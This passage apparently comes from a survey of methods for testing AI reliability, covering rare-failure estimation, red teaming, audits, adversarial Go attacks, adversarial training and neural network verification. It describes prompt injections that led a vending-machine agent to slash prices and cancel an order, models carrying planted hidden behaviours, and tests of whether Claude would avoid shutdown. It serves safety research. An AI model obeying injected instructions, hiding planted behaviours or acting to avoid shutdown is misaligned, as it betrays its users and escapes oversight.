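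*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a loss that stays finite at zero and has a setting for how heavily to penalise underestimates. It also introduces GA-AMLS, an estimation method that reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. The method estimates the probability that the target token's score comes within a certain distance of the top score, then the probability that it comes closer still, and multiplies the results. Six steps of 10% each would give a probability of one in a million.

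On Wu and Hilton's test, the best method depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized. When they were penalized about as much as overestimates, GA-AMLS had the lowest loss on two of the three models and tied for lowest on the third. When they were penalized much more, the older method of recombining internal states did better because it tended to overestimate. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, so their lead in the original test may have come partly from the adjustment.

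This method's overestimates seem to come from a false assumption of independence, which may not cause overestimates on a different model. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer a method that errs on the high side, but can't rely on this one to do so.

### Failures that cluster on a few inputs

A tester who uses importance sampling has to decide which inputs to oversample. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, a May 2026 study named after the target of 99.999% success, uses observed failures to make that choice. The researchers made about 100,000 versions of each of nine school mathematics problems by varying the names and numbers. They tested three fairly small models, using the most common of several answers to each problem as the model's answer.

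The failures were highly concentrated at particular input values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a problem about sweetened coffee, 86% of the errors by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct occurred when the recipe's ratio included one cup of water, which the model wrongly converted into 16 teaspoons. In another problem, 81% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite occurred when an area was 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

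To find such clusters automatically, the researchers first draw every name and number with equal probability. They then make the values that appear in failed problems more likely in the next round, and repeat this ten times. Before the final estimate, they mix in 10% to 50% of the original distribution. With a 10% share, no failure can count as more than ten failures, which limits jumps like the one a single modern-date failure caused in the earlier example.

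Sampling from the learned distribution took up to 156 times fewer inferences than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. The largest reduction was for Gemini on one problem, with a majority vote over 16 answers. On the same problem, the reduction was by a factor of 2.75 with eight answers and only 1.06 with four. Most of the other reductions were by factors between 1 and 17, and in a few cases the learned distribution took slightly more inferences than uniform sampling.

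The savings grew with the number of votes because voting removes many of the random errors in System A and leaves the repeatable ones in System B. The study is therefore good evidence that repeatable failures cluster, but weaker evidence about the failures of single answers. The learning process also cannot start until it finds a failure, so when a model made no mistakes on a problem in a million inferences, the researchers could report only the upper limit on the failure rate given by ordinary counting, about five in a million.

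The method distinguished between models that all scored above 99.9%. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of versions and Qwen on 0.061%, a difference that an ordinary test of a few hundred questions would miss.

### Forecasting the worst input in a large deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) ask how a developer who has tested 1,000 prompts can estimate the chance of a failure on the worst of the next 100,000. Such a failure can depend on both a rare prompt and randomness in the model's output. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, rely on the fact that even when a model answers a prompt correctly, it may have had a one-in-1,000 chance of answering it badly.

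For each prompt, they measure the probability f that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. In the notation used for success rates, f = 1 − p_x. They convert it into a score,

−log(−log f)

which rises with f and spreads out the very small probabilities. The score is −2.6 for f of one in a million, −1.9 for one in 1,000 and 0.4 for one half.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests a simple pattern for the highest scores. In many cases, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above a given level falls along a straight line as the level rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. If Q(n) is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, the line gives

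log(1/n) = a · Q(n) + b

where the slope a is negative. Since log(1/n) is −log n, this rearranges to

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Converting Q(n) back gives the forecast of f for the worst prompt, exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

Suppose the line passes through a score of −2.0 for one prompt in 100 and −1.7 for one in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n adds 0.3, so the forecast for 100,000 prompts is −1.1. The failure probability of the worst prompt would then rise from about 0.4% in the test to about 5% in deployment. The paper prints the formula with −b instead of +b, which appears to be a mistake because −b would give 98% in this example. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, print it with +b.

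Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on prompts that sought harmful information from Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. On average, the forecast for the worst prompt was wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for a deployment of 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

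These errors are small relative to the range of the probabilities, which covered tens of orders of magnitude. Mistaking 10^−30 for 10^−32 counts as much as mistaking 10% for 0.1%. In multiple-choice tests of whether Claude would choose actions such as avoiding a shutdown, where probabilities were higher, the average error was only 0.06 orders of magnitude. It rose to 0.19 in the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had made the unwanted choice the more likely one.

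The method can also forecast the chance of at least one failure in a whole deployment. Jones and colleagues found that this chance could be high even when no single prompt was particularly dangerous, because many small probabilities add up. They did not study deployments where the prompts differ in kind from those in the test.

### When the forecast is too low

The forecasts for the worst prompt were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve method. According to Schwarzer and Niekum, the forecasts tend to be too high because their method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the level that about one prompt in 1,001 exceeds. That score usually belongs a little further out on the logarithmic scale, so the fitted line climbs too quickly. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a 2026 conference paper on the same approach, calls overestimation the safety-favorable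 direction.

A curved tail, in which scores rise faster than a straight line, can push the forecast the other way. So can a rare kind of input that is missing from the test. This is harder to detect because the scores of ordinary prompts may give no sign of it, and no method of fitting the line can recover information that is not in the data.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts were also too low on real data. They used toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and counted an answer as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for the next 2,050, a deployment only about eight times the size of the test.

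They propose changing the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large imitation deployment, and use the forecast's error as the training loss. To keep the model from becoming more predictable by becoming more dangerous, they allow only changes that lower the risk scores. In a game where a model must never reveal a password, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, while training the model only to be safer reduced it less than sixfold. A gentler version reduced the error on the toxic prompts by a median factor of 3.3. The method does not help with rare kinds of input that the developers have not collected for the large training set.

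### Amplifying rare outputs

For a single prompt, a tester can make failures more common by changing the model instead of the input. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues create less safe versions of a model, sample answers from them, and use importance sampling to estimate how often the original would give the same harmful answers. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

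Logit-path extrapolation instead measures the failure rate in several altered models and uses the trend to estimate the original model's rate. The method needs two versions of a model, one of which fails more often, such as the versions before and after safety training. Each version gives scores, called "logits", to possible next tokens. To make an altered model, the method shifts the original's scores at each token by a chosen multiple of the difference between the two versions' scores.

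Suppose a model must choose between a secure and an insecure way to complete a line of code. It chooses the insecure one 1% of the time before safety training and 0.1% afterward, so training divided the odds by about ten. Applying the reverse of that change to the 1% model raises its failure rate to about 9%, and applying it again raises the rate to 51%. While failures are uncommon, each step multiplies the rate by a similar factor, so the logarithm of the rate follows a nearly straight line. The line bends near 50% because the rate cannot exceed 100%. A tester can therefore measure a few points where failures are fairly common and extend the line down to estimate the failure rate of the model of interest. For real answers of many tokens, a straight line is not guaranteed, and researchers rely on having observed one.

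Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz demonstrate this on a small coding task in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (October 2026). The open model Qwen3-8B has to complete a function that compares two secret tokens. The secure answer uses a comparison designed so that its running time does not reveal how much of a guess is right, and the model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test. Two thousand attempts usually produced no failures before or after training on secure code, so the researchers could not tell whether the training had helped. Direct sampling needed a few hundred thousand attempts to show that it had. Four points on the amplified path took 4,096 attempts, about 87 times fewer, and the line through them came within a factor of about 2.5 of both measured rates. The researchers say the close match was partly luck.

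### One amplified batch instead of several

ALE reduces the number of answers that need checking. It first samples answers at many points on the path, without checking them, and measures how far each altered model's answers have moved from the base model's. It uses these distances to estimate where the failure rate is high enough to measure but the line is still straight. It then generates and checks a single batch of 1,024 answers at that point. In the secret-token task, 124 of them were failures.

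One point is not enough to draw a line, so the method also needs the slope, which it gets from the failed answers. For each, it calculates how quickly the logarithm of that answer's probability changes along the path, and the average over the failures equals the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. If the measured rate is P* and the slope is s, the estimated rate d steps back along the path is

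P* · exp(−s · d)

A small error in the slope causes a large error in the estimate when extrapolating over many steps. With a measured rate of 12% and a slope of 1.5, extrapolating back 5.5 steps gives a rate of about three in 100,000. A slope 10% higher would reduce that estimate by more than half.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts on 41 targets, with failure rates down to a few in 100,000. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of them. Its main advantage was that fewer answers had to be checked. On short pieces of code, a rival method based on importance sampling used about 56,000 answers and needed all of them checked, while ALE generated about 50,000 and checked only 14,000. The rival was slightly more accurate there, with a typical error factor of 1.19 against ALE's 1.36. All the tests used one model with fixed prompts and short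 code, so they don't show how well ALE works for long conversations or agents.

### Failures that amplification misses

A model can fail at the same task in several ways, and amplification may make only some of them common. Suppose a model writes a plain equality test once in 500,000 attempts and a leaky loop once in 20,000. If the altered model writes many equality tests but almost no loops, an estimate based on its failures may cover only the equality tests, which would make it 26 times too low.

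Reichherzer and colleagues looked for this problem in 12 targets that involved whole functions, where failures can take several forms. They measured the share of failures found by direct sampling for which the same program also appeared in the amplified batch. For one target the share was zero, and importance sampling from the amplified batch gave an estimate 77 times too low, while ALE's extrapolation was 31% too high. For another target, with a true rate of one in 10,000, importance sampling gave an estimate 11 times too high because one rare failure happened to appear and had a very large weight.

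Extrapolation gave the closest estimate for all five targets where the amplified batch contained 82% or less of the failures. Importance sampling was closer for all seven targets where the batch contained 90% or more, and for one of these the extrapolation was five times too high. Extrapolation was therefore less affected by failures missing from the batch, but it was still about eight times too low for the rarest target, where the batch contained only 12% of the failures.

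The extrapolation can succeed even when the amplified model fails in different ways, because the total failure rate may still follow the line. This held in these tests, but no theorem guarantees it. To check how many kinds of failure the batch missed, an auditor would need the large direct sample that the method is supposed to replace. ALE calculates both estimates from the same batch, and a disagreement between them is a useful warning, but both were too low for that rarest target.

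Weighted ensemble sampling does not alter the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers to the same prompt and pause them at regular intervals. They copy the partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure and drop some of the others, adjusting the weights so that the total probability stays the same. For example, 100 partial answers might start with a weight of 0.01 each, and five of them might look dangerous. If the method copies those five to make 50 and cuts the other 95 to 50, each dangerous answer has a weight of 0.001 and each of the others 0.019. If ten of the dangerous answers and none of the others fail, the estimated failure rate is 1%.

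The estimate is right on average no matter how the researchers group the partial answers, but bad grouping makes it useless in practice. With random grouping, about 91% of runs on one test found no failures. Good grouping, based partly on the model's internal states, was about twice as efficient as direct sampling in the best cases. The failure in that test had a probability of about one in 80,000, and the estimates still varied from run to run by more than their average.

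This gain is modest, but the method's samples can be reused if the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues broadened the definition, estimates from the old samples were off by 1% to 14%. Two methods that had concentrated on the original kind of failure gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had hardly sampled the new kinds.

### What testers need to use these methods

| Method | What it estimates | Model access | Other requirements |
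|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over inputs | Share of inputs that fail | Answers alone can be enough | Known input probabilities, and some failing inputs |
| Estimates from internal states | Share of inputs that fail | Internal activations or parameters | A specified input distribution and assumptions about the model's internal structure |
| Extreme-value forecasting | Failure probability of the worst of n inputs | Token probabilities, or many answers per prompt | Test inputs that represent future use |
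| Logit-path extrapolation and ALE | Failure probability on given prompts | Full token probabilities from two versions | A version that fails more often in similar ways |
| Weighted ensemble sampling | Failure probability on one prompt | Control over partial answers, and usually internal states | A useful sign of which partial answers may fail |

Every method needs a definition of failure that someone can apply to thousands of answers. A program can easily recognise an insecure comparison or a wrong sum, but bad medical advice is much harder to define.

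Developers have more access to their models than outsiders do. A customer of a hosted model can vary the numbers in a prompt and count wrong answers, but usually cannot see the internal states or get the version from before safety training. An outside auditor could use ALE on a commercial model only if the company provided the token probabilities of both versions.

Knowing the input distribution is the hardest requirement to meet in real use. In the five-nines study, the researchers knew the exact probability of every problem because they had written the templates, but nobody knows the probability that a user will send a particular email for summarising. Wu and Hilton suggest generating the inputs with another language model, which would make the probabilities available. The resulting failure rate would apply to real users only as far as the model imitated them accurately.

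## Searching for failing inputs and training them away

To repair a failure, a developer needs an example of it but doesn't need to know how often users will trigger it. Testers can therefore search for failing inputs directly. Most searches are a loop in which the tester proposes an input, runs the system on it, scores how close the system came to failing, and uses the score to choose the next input.

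The score makes this search faster than random testing. Suppose a filter estimates the probability that a sentence is violent and blocks anything above 5%. A violent sentence that scores 60% is correctly blocked, but if changing one word lowers the score to 40%, the tester can keep that change and try others. With some failures, such as the backdoor planted in the Pythia model, the score doesn't show that an input is getting close.

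### People and models as attackers

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail. People originally did most of this work, but developers increasingly train models to do it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. A prompt injection is text planted in something an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, that gets the agent to follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's.

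GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the target model and revises it based on what the target did. In an earlier test with a different attacker model, attempts that built on each other worked better than the same number of independent attempts, and the gap grew with the number of attempts.

The researchers compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming competition. They replaced the human-written attacks with new ones that models wrote against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it couldn't test its attacks, and better when it could query the target. GPT-Red did best. But people had already chosen the scenarios and the attacker's goals, so the comparison mostly measures skill at writing attacks. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may come up with kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

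GPT-Red also worked against a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

### Automated audits

Other tools look for unwanted behaviour such as deception. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes several from 2025. Petri tests a researcher's suspicion about a target model. An auditor model invents a scenario, simulates the target's tools and talks to the target over many turns. Bloom examines one behaviour in more depth. Researchers also used auditing agents to test Claude Opus 4 before its release.

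If an audit finds nothing, the model may be sound or the auditor may be weak. *AuditBench* (2026) distinguishes between the two by using models with deliberately planted problems. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a political loyalty, that the model does not disclose when asked. An automated investigator tries to discover the behaviour.

Some tools that did well on their own did not help the investigator much. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the target. Models were easier to audit when the researchers had planted the behaviour with synthetic documents than when they had used demonstrations. An auditor's record on one kind of planted behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how well it would find another kind, or a behaviour that arose by accident.

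*ANCHOR* reports that in audits for deliberate misuse, existing auditor models often refuse to play a malicious user or play one ineffectively, which makes the target look safer than it is.

### Making rare traffic situations common

A search usually shows that failures exist without showing how common they are. Importance sampling can show both if testers know how much more often each situation occurs in the search than in real life. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to driverless cars.

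The researchers first built a simulation in which the surrounding cars drive as people do in recorded traffic. They then trained a neural network to make selected cars do something dangerous at selected moments, such as cutting in front of the car under test. Most moments in traffic cannot lead to a crash, so the network learns nothing from them. In one experiment, the researchers discarded more than 99% of the time steps for this reason, and the network failed to learn when they kept those steps.

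On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed about once in 6.3 million short drives in ordinary traffic and about once in 310 with the dangerous drivers. Each crash with the dangerous drivers therefore counted, on average, as about 1/20,000 of a crash. Estimating the true crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 drives instead of 190 million, or 2,100 times fewer. This reduction is smaller than the 20,000-fold increase in crashes because the crashes have different weights, which adds noise to the average.

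In tests on two physical tracks, a real car drove among simulated ones. The estimates took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each for the same precision in ordinary traffic. The reported speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times comes from this range of experiments. It counts only the number of tests, not the work of building the simulation and training the dangerous drivers.

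Finding more crashes does not always improve the estimate of the crash rate. With another training method, the simulated drivers caused more and more crashes, but the estimate was too low. The simulation also varied only the roads and the other vehicles, so it could not find failures caused by bad weather.

In October 2026, the same group (Liu, Wang and colleagues) published *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, which tests Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They ran the system for about 3,500 laps of a simulated town and estimated about one crash every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. In separate tests of 14 basic skills, the system passed six. It hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk in 79% of cases.

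A system this unreliable would soon crash in ordinary simulated traffic too, so the search was more useful for finding a subtler fault. If another car edged into a small roundabout at certain positions relative to the system's car, the system planned a new path and then got stuck. A fixed list of test scenarios could easily have missed this fault, because it appeared only at those positions. The researchers reported it to the developers, who fixed it.

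The researchers gave the software the exact positions of all other vehicles, so the results do not cover detection errors by the car's sensors. The crash estimate also depends on the traffic model. The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), assumes that the number of crashes caused by a given human error is proportional to how often people make it.

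### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

A search for failing inputs can also find serious failures in a system that almost never fails in ordinary use. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it plays better when it examines more positions before each move.

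The researchers trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but could not see the network's parameters. An untrained attacker would have lost every game to full-strength KataGo and learned little about how to win, so it started against an early, weak version and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

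The first attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. When the researchers added a rule to prevent this, that attacker lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the protected version and found a different weakness, which the method now called the cyclic attack exploits. The attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

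The new attacker won 95.7% of games against the protected KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

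Amateurs could easily beat the attacker, because it was a poor Go player that had learned to exploit one program. But a Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from its games and, without computer help, used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost certainly win.

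KataGo had been public since 2019, and many people, including professionals, had played against it, apparently without finding this weakness. It learned by playing against itself. Both sides in such a game misjudge the same positions, so neither exploits the mistake and training rarely corrects it. Good human players also had no reason to try a plan that would fail against a competent opponent. Millions of ordinary games therefore provided little evidence of how well KataGo would play these positions.

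### Three defences against the Go attack

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of removing the weakness. They trained new attackers against each defended program. The table shows the highest reported win rate for a new attacker against each program when the program examined 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | What changed | Attacker's win rate |
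|---|---|---|
| Training on known positions | Some practice games started from cyclic positions | 56% |
| Repeated attack and defence | Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 42% |
| A different network design | A transformer replaced the usual convolutional network | 78% |

KataGo's developer introduced the first defence in December 2022. It stopped the original attacker completely, but an attacker with further training could win again by using a larger ring. Another attacker used a new trick that did not involve a ring, and won 91% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo that examined 512 positions per move.

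In the second defence, the researchers repeatedly trained the program against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved program. The program learned to beat the earlier attackers in more than 95% of games, but still lost to new ones. One attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program, won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move. The attacker won only 4% when the program examined 4,096, so the defence gave some protection.

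The third defence used a transformer instead of a convolutional network, to test the idea that convolutional networks have trouble recognising large rings because they build up their view of the board from small areas. A transformer can combine information from across the board directly, but this one had the same weakness. It lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. It was also weaker than KataGo, playing at about the level of the best human players.

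The networks seemed to learn some variations of the ring without learning the general idea, which lets a person who understands it handle all the variations about equally well. Tseng and colleagues conclude that robustness will be even harder to achieve outside Go, where the rules are less clear and attackers have more options. That is plausible, but Go programs have an unusual handicap, because they learn almost entirely from games against themselves. Later versions of KataGo may also defend better than the May 2024 version, the newest one tested.

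Finding attacks for the arms race took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. The researchers therefore think faster ways of finding varied attacks might eventually make a Go program robust.

### What counts as a successful repair

Adversarial training means finding inputs on which a model fails and adding them to its training. Developers can rerun those inputs to check that the model now handles them. To find out whether it also handles similar inputs, they need a new search that adapts to the repaired model. KataGo's first defence worked on the original inputs, but a new search found similar ones on which it failed.

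Neither check shows whether the total failure rate has fallen. Suppose a model fails on one request in 1,000, and a search finds 10,000 failing prompts that all involve the same mistake with dates. If that mistake causes 1% of the model's failures in real use, fixing it completely reduces the failure rate only from 0.1% to 0.099%. As in the earlier example of a system with many rare faults, the number of fixes is a poor measure of progress. Developers need a random sample of real requests, or a weighted estimate like the one for driverless cars, to measure the improvement.

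When failures happen by accident, users benefit mainly from a lower total failure rate. Fixing similar inputs is more important when someone is trying to cause failures, because an attacker can switch to inputs that still work.

### Redwood's experiment with violent stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research measured both resistance to new attacks and failures on ordinary inputs. The system had a simple task. Given three sentences of a story, it had to add a fourth in which no one was injured. One language model wrote possible sentences, and a second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that each was injurious and blocked any above a threshold. The system failed if the classifier accepted an injurious sentence.

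The researchers trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples, then attacked it in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier rated as safe. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased these passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on data that included the passages found so far.

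| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injurious passages missed in the ordinary test data | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Training roughly doubled the time needed to find a new failure, which is evidence that it also corrected errors on some inputs similar to those used in training. However, a contractor with the tool could still find a failure in the final classifier in less than half an hour. The ordinary test showed no improvement, but its two misses were too few to reliably detect even a halving of the failure rate.

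The classifier had few misses largely because its threshold was very strict. It blocked any sentence with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of being injurious, and so rejected about a quarter of harmless passages. Readers still rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones. Such a strict threshold might cause more problems in a system that cannot write another sentence when one is blocked.

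Redwood later said that its first public account of the project had been too positive. The team had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, but they still saw failures in random samples. One researcher also spent about 40 minutes using the tool to produce a blatantly violent example that got past the classifier.

The team suspected the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. Most attacks were borderline cases, because the contractors had been told to get the lowest possible score and the most obvious injuries were hard to disguise. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting the final set of attacks, so contractors could keep reusing the same tricks. Redwood did not take the result as proof that adversarial training fails, since a larger model and more frequent updates might have done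 better.

### Adversarial training on a larger scale

OpenAI's recent work includes both of those changes. GPT-Red trained alongside the models it attacked, so each side kept adapting to the other. In early experiments with only one target, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Training against several targets encouraged it to look for each one's particular weaknesses. The whole run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

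OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. To test whether the model had learned to resist attacks beyond its training examples, the researchers trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out some datasets and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out group, and 89% in the best case. This is good evidence that the training fixed failures on some similar inputs, and that many attacks still worked.

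In a new search based on the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the original human attacks, after the researchers corrected one grading mistake. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red could revise each attack after seeing GPT-5.6's response, but letting it do so is a weaker test than training a new attacker against GPT-5.6. In Go, a defence that completely stopped the original attacker still failed against a retrained one.

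The kind of attack used in training also affects how well a model resists different attacks. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a language model against an attacker that learned at the same time. The model resisted several other attack methods better than models with alternative defences did. Its advantage was greatest against attacks written in readable language, the kind its training had focused on.

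All these methods have to find a failing input before they can train on it. Latent adversarial training, which Tseng and colleagues suggest as a possible next step for Go, instead changes the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it processes an ordinary input. An algorithm searches for small changes that make the model fail, and training teaches the model to behave correctly despite them. This could protect against a trigger that nobody has found, if the trigger would affect the activations in a similar way. But some of the changes may not correspond to any possible input, so training could be wasted on failures that would never occur and leave the model vulnerable to real ones.

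## Proving that no failing input exists

A search that finds no failures may simply have missed them. A mathematical proof can rule failures out, but only for the inputs and the kind of failure that it covers. Researchers choose a set of inputs X and a property P, and try to prove that

for every x in X, f(x) has property P

where f is the network. For an image classifier, X might contain every version of one photograph in which each colour value is at most one brightness step (1/255 of the full range) from the original, and P might be that the label stays "cat". Testing all of these versions is impossible. A tiny image with 3,072 colour values has more than 10^1,465 of them, because each value can go down, stay the same or go up.

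### Bounding every output at once

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, follows a whole range of values through the network instead of a single input. Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons. Each neuron passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, a rule called ReLU. The neurons compute

h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x)

and the network's output is y = h₁ + h₂. Suppose that y must never exceed 1.5.

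Each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2. That does not prove the requirement, although the network meets it. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval bounds don't rule this out because they don't account for both neurons depending on the same input.

The problem gets worse in deeper networks, since each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and widens them further. If each layer made the range twice as wide as it should be, the range after ten layers would be about 1,000 times too wide. The method would still never approve a network that breaks the requirement, but it would fail to approve many that meet it.

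Tighter methods bound each neuron with a straight line instead of a fixed number. In the example, h₁ is never above (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x, which proves y is at most 1. In larger networks these bounds also become loose, because a straight line only approximates what a neuron does.

A complete verifier splits the problem into cases and, given enough time, always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. If x is negative or zero, h₁ is 0 and y is between 0 and 1. If x is positive, h₂ is 0 and y is again at most 1. Plain intervals are enough once the cases are separate. But every neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons could produce about 10^15 cases. Practical verifiers therefore use bounds to settle as many cases as possible before splitting further.

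### What verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual competition that provides the best evidence of what these programs can do. Thirteen programs attempted up to 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. It settled 3,164 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

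SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal program that uses bounds without splitting, produced only 544 proofs. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of splitting, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU and the designers of some benchmarks had removed problems that simple bounds could solve.

The table shows the winner's results on five benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
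|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Turn advice follows safety rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives small changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Label survives small changes to all pixels | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives changes of one brightness step | 123 | 0 | 77 |
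| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Label stays the same throughout a box of numerical inputs | 418 | 662 | 0 |

A network's number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The winner proved every property of VGG16 but left more than a third of the transformer problems unsettled, although those networks are nearly 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the design behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The transformer benchmark also excluded easy problems and allowed only 100 seconds per problem, compared with an average of 20 minutes for VGG16.

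A lower-ranked program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. Their correctness is hard to judge because the competition usually detects a false proof only when another program finds a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already removed images for which they could find one.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One such classifier labelled 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while ordinary classifiers score well above 90%. α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% of the images that the classifier would still give the correct label after any change of up to two brightness steps. A network trained to withstand changes of up to eight steps labelled 57.2% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it would withstand changes of that size for 35.5%.

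The sentence benchmark shows how hard it is to apply these methods to text. Its designers generated rewordings of a sentence, used a language model to turn each one into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing the results. The verifier checked a small classifier on every point in that box but did not check the language model that produced the numbers. A rewording that nobody generated could fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any real sentence.

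*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an attempt to certify that a complete language model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from 2019, keeps the same next token under tiny changes to its internal numbers. At one level of change, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. This is not a strict proof, because the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of two, and the evidence for that factor is tests in which it produced no false certificates.

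### When a proof can be wrong

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a deployed network rounds its sums, and its results can vary with the hardware and batch size. A network proved to meet a requirement by a tiny margin could therefore still violate it in use. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, can account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Verifiers also have bugs. The competition marked 94 of NeuralSAT's results, 58 of nnenum's and one of the winner's as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such results, even though its developers built it in two months with Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues want to eventually require every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

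### Randomised smoothing

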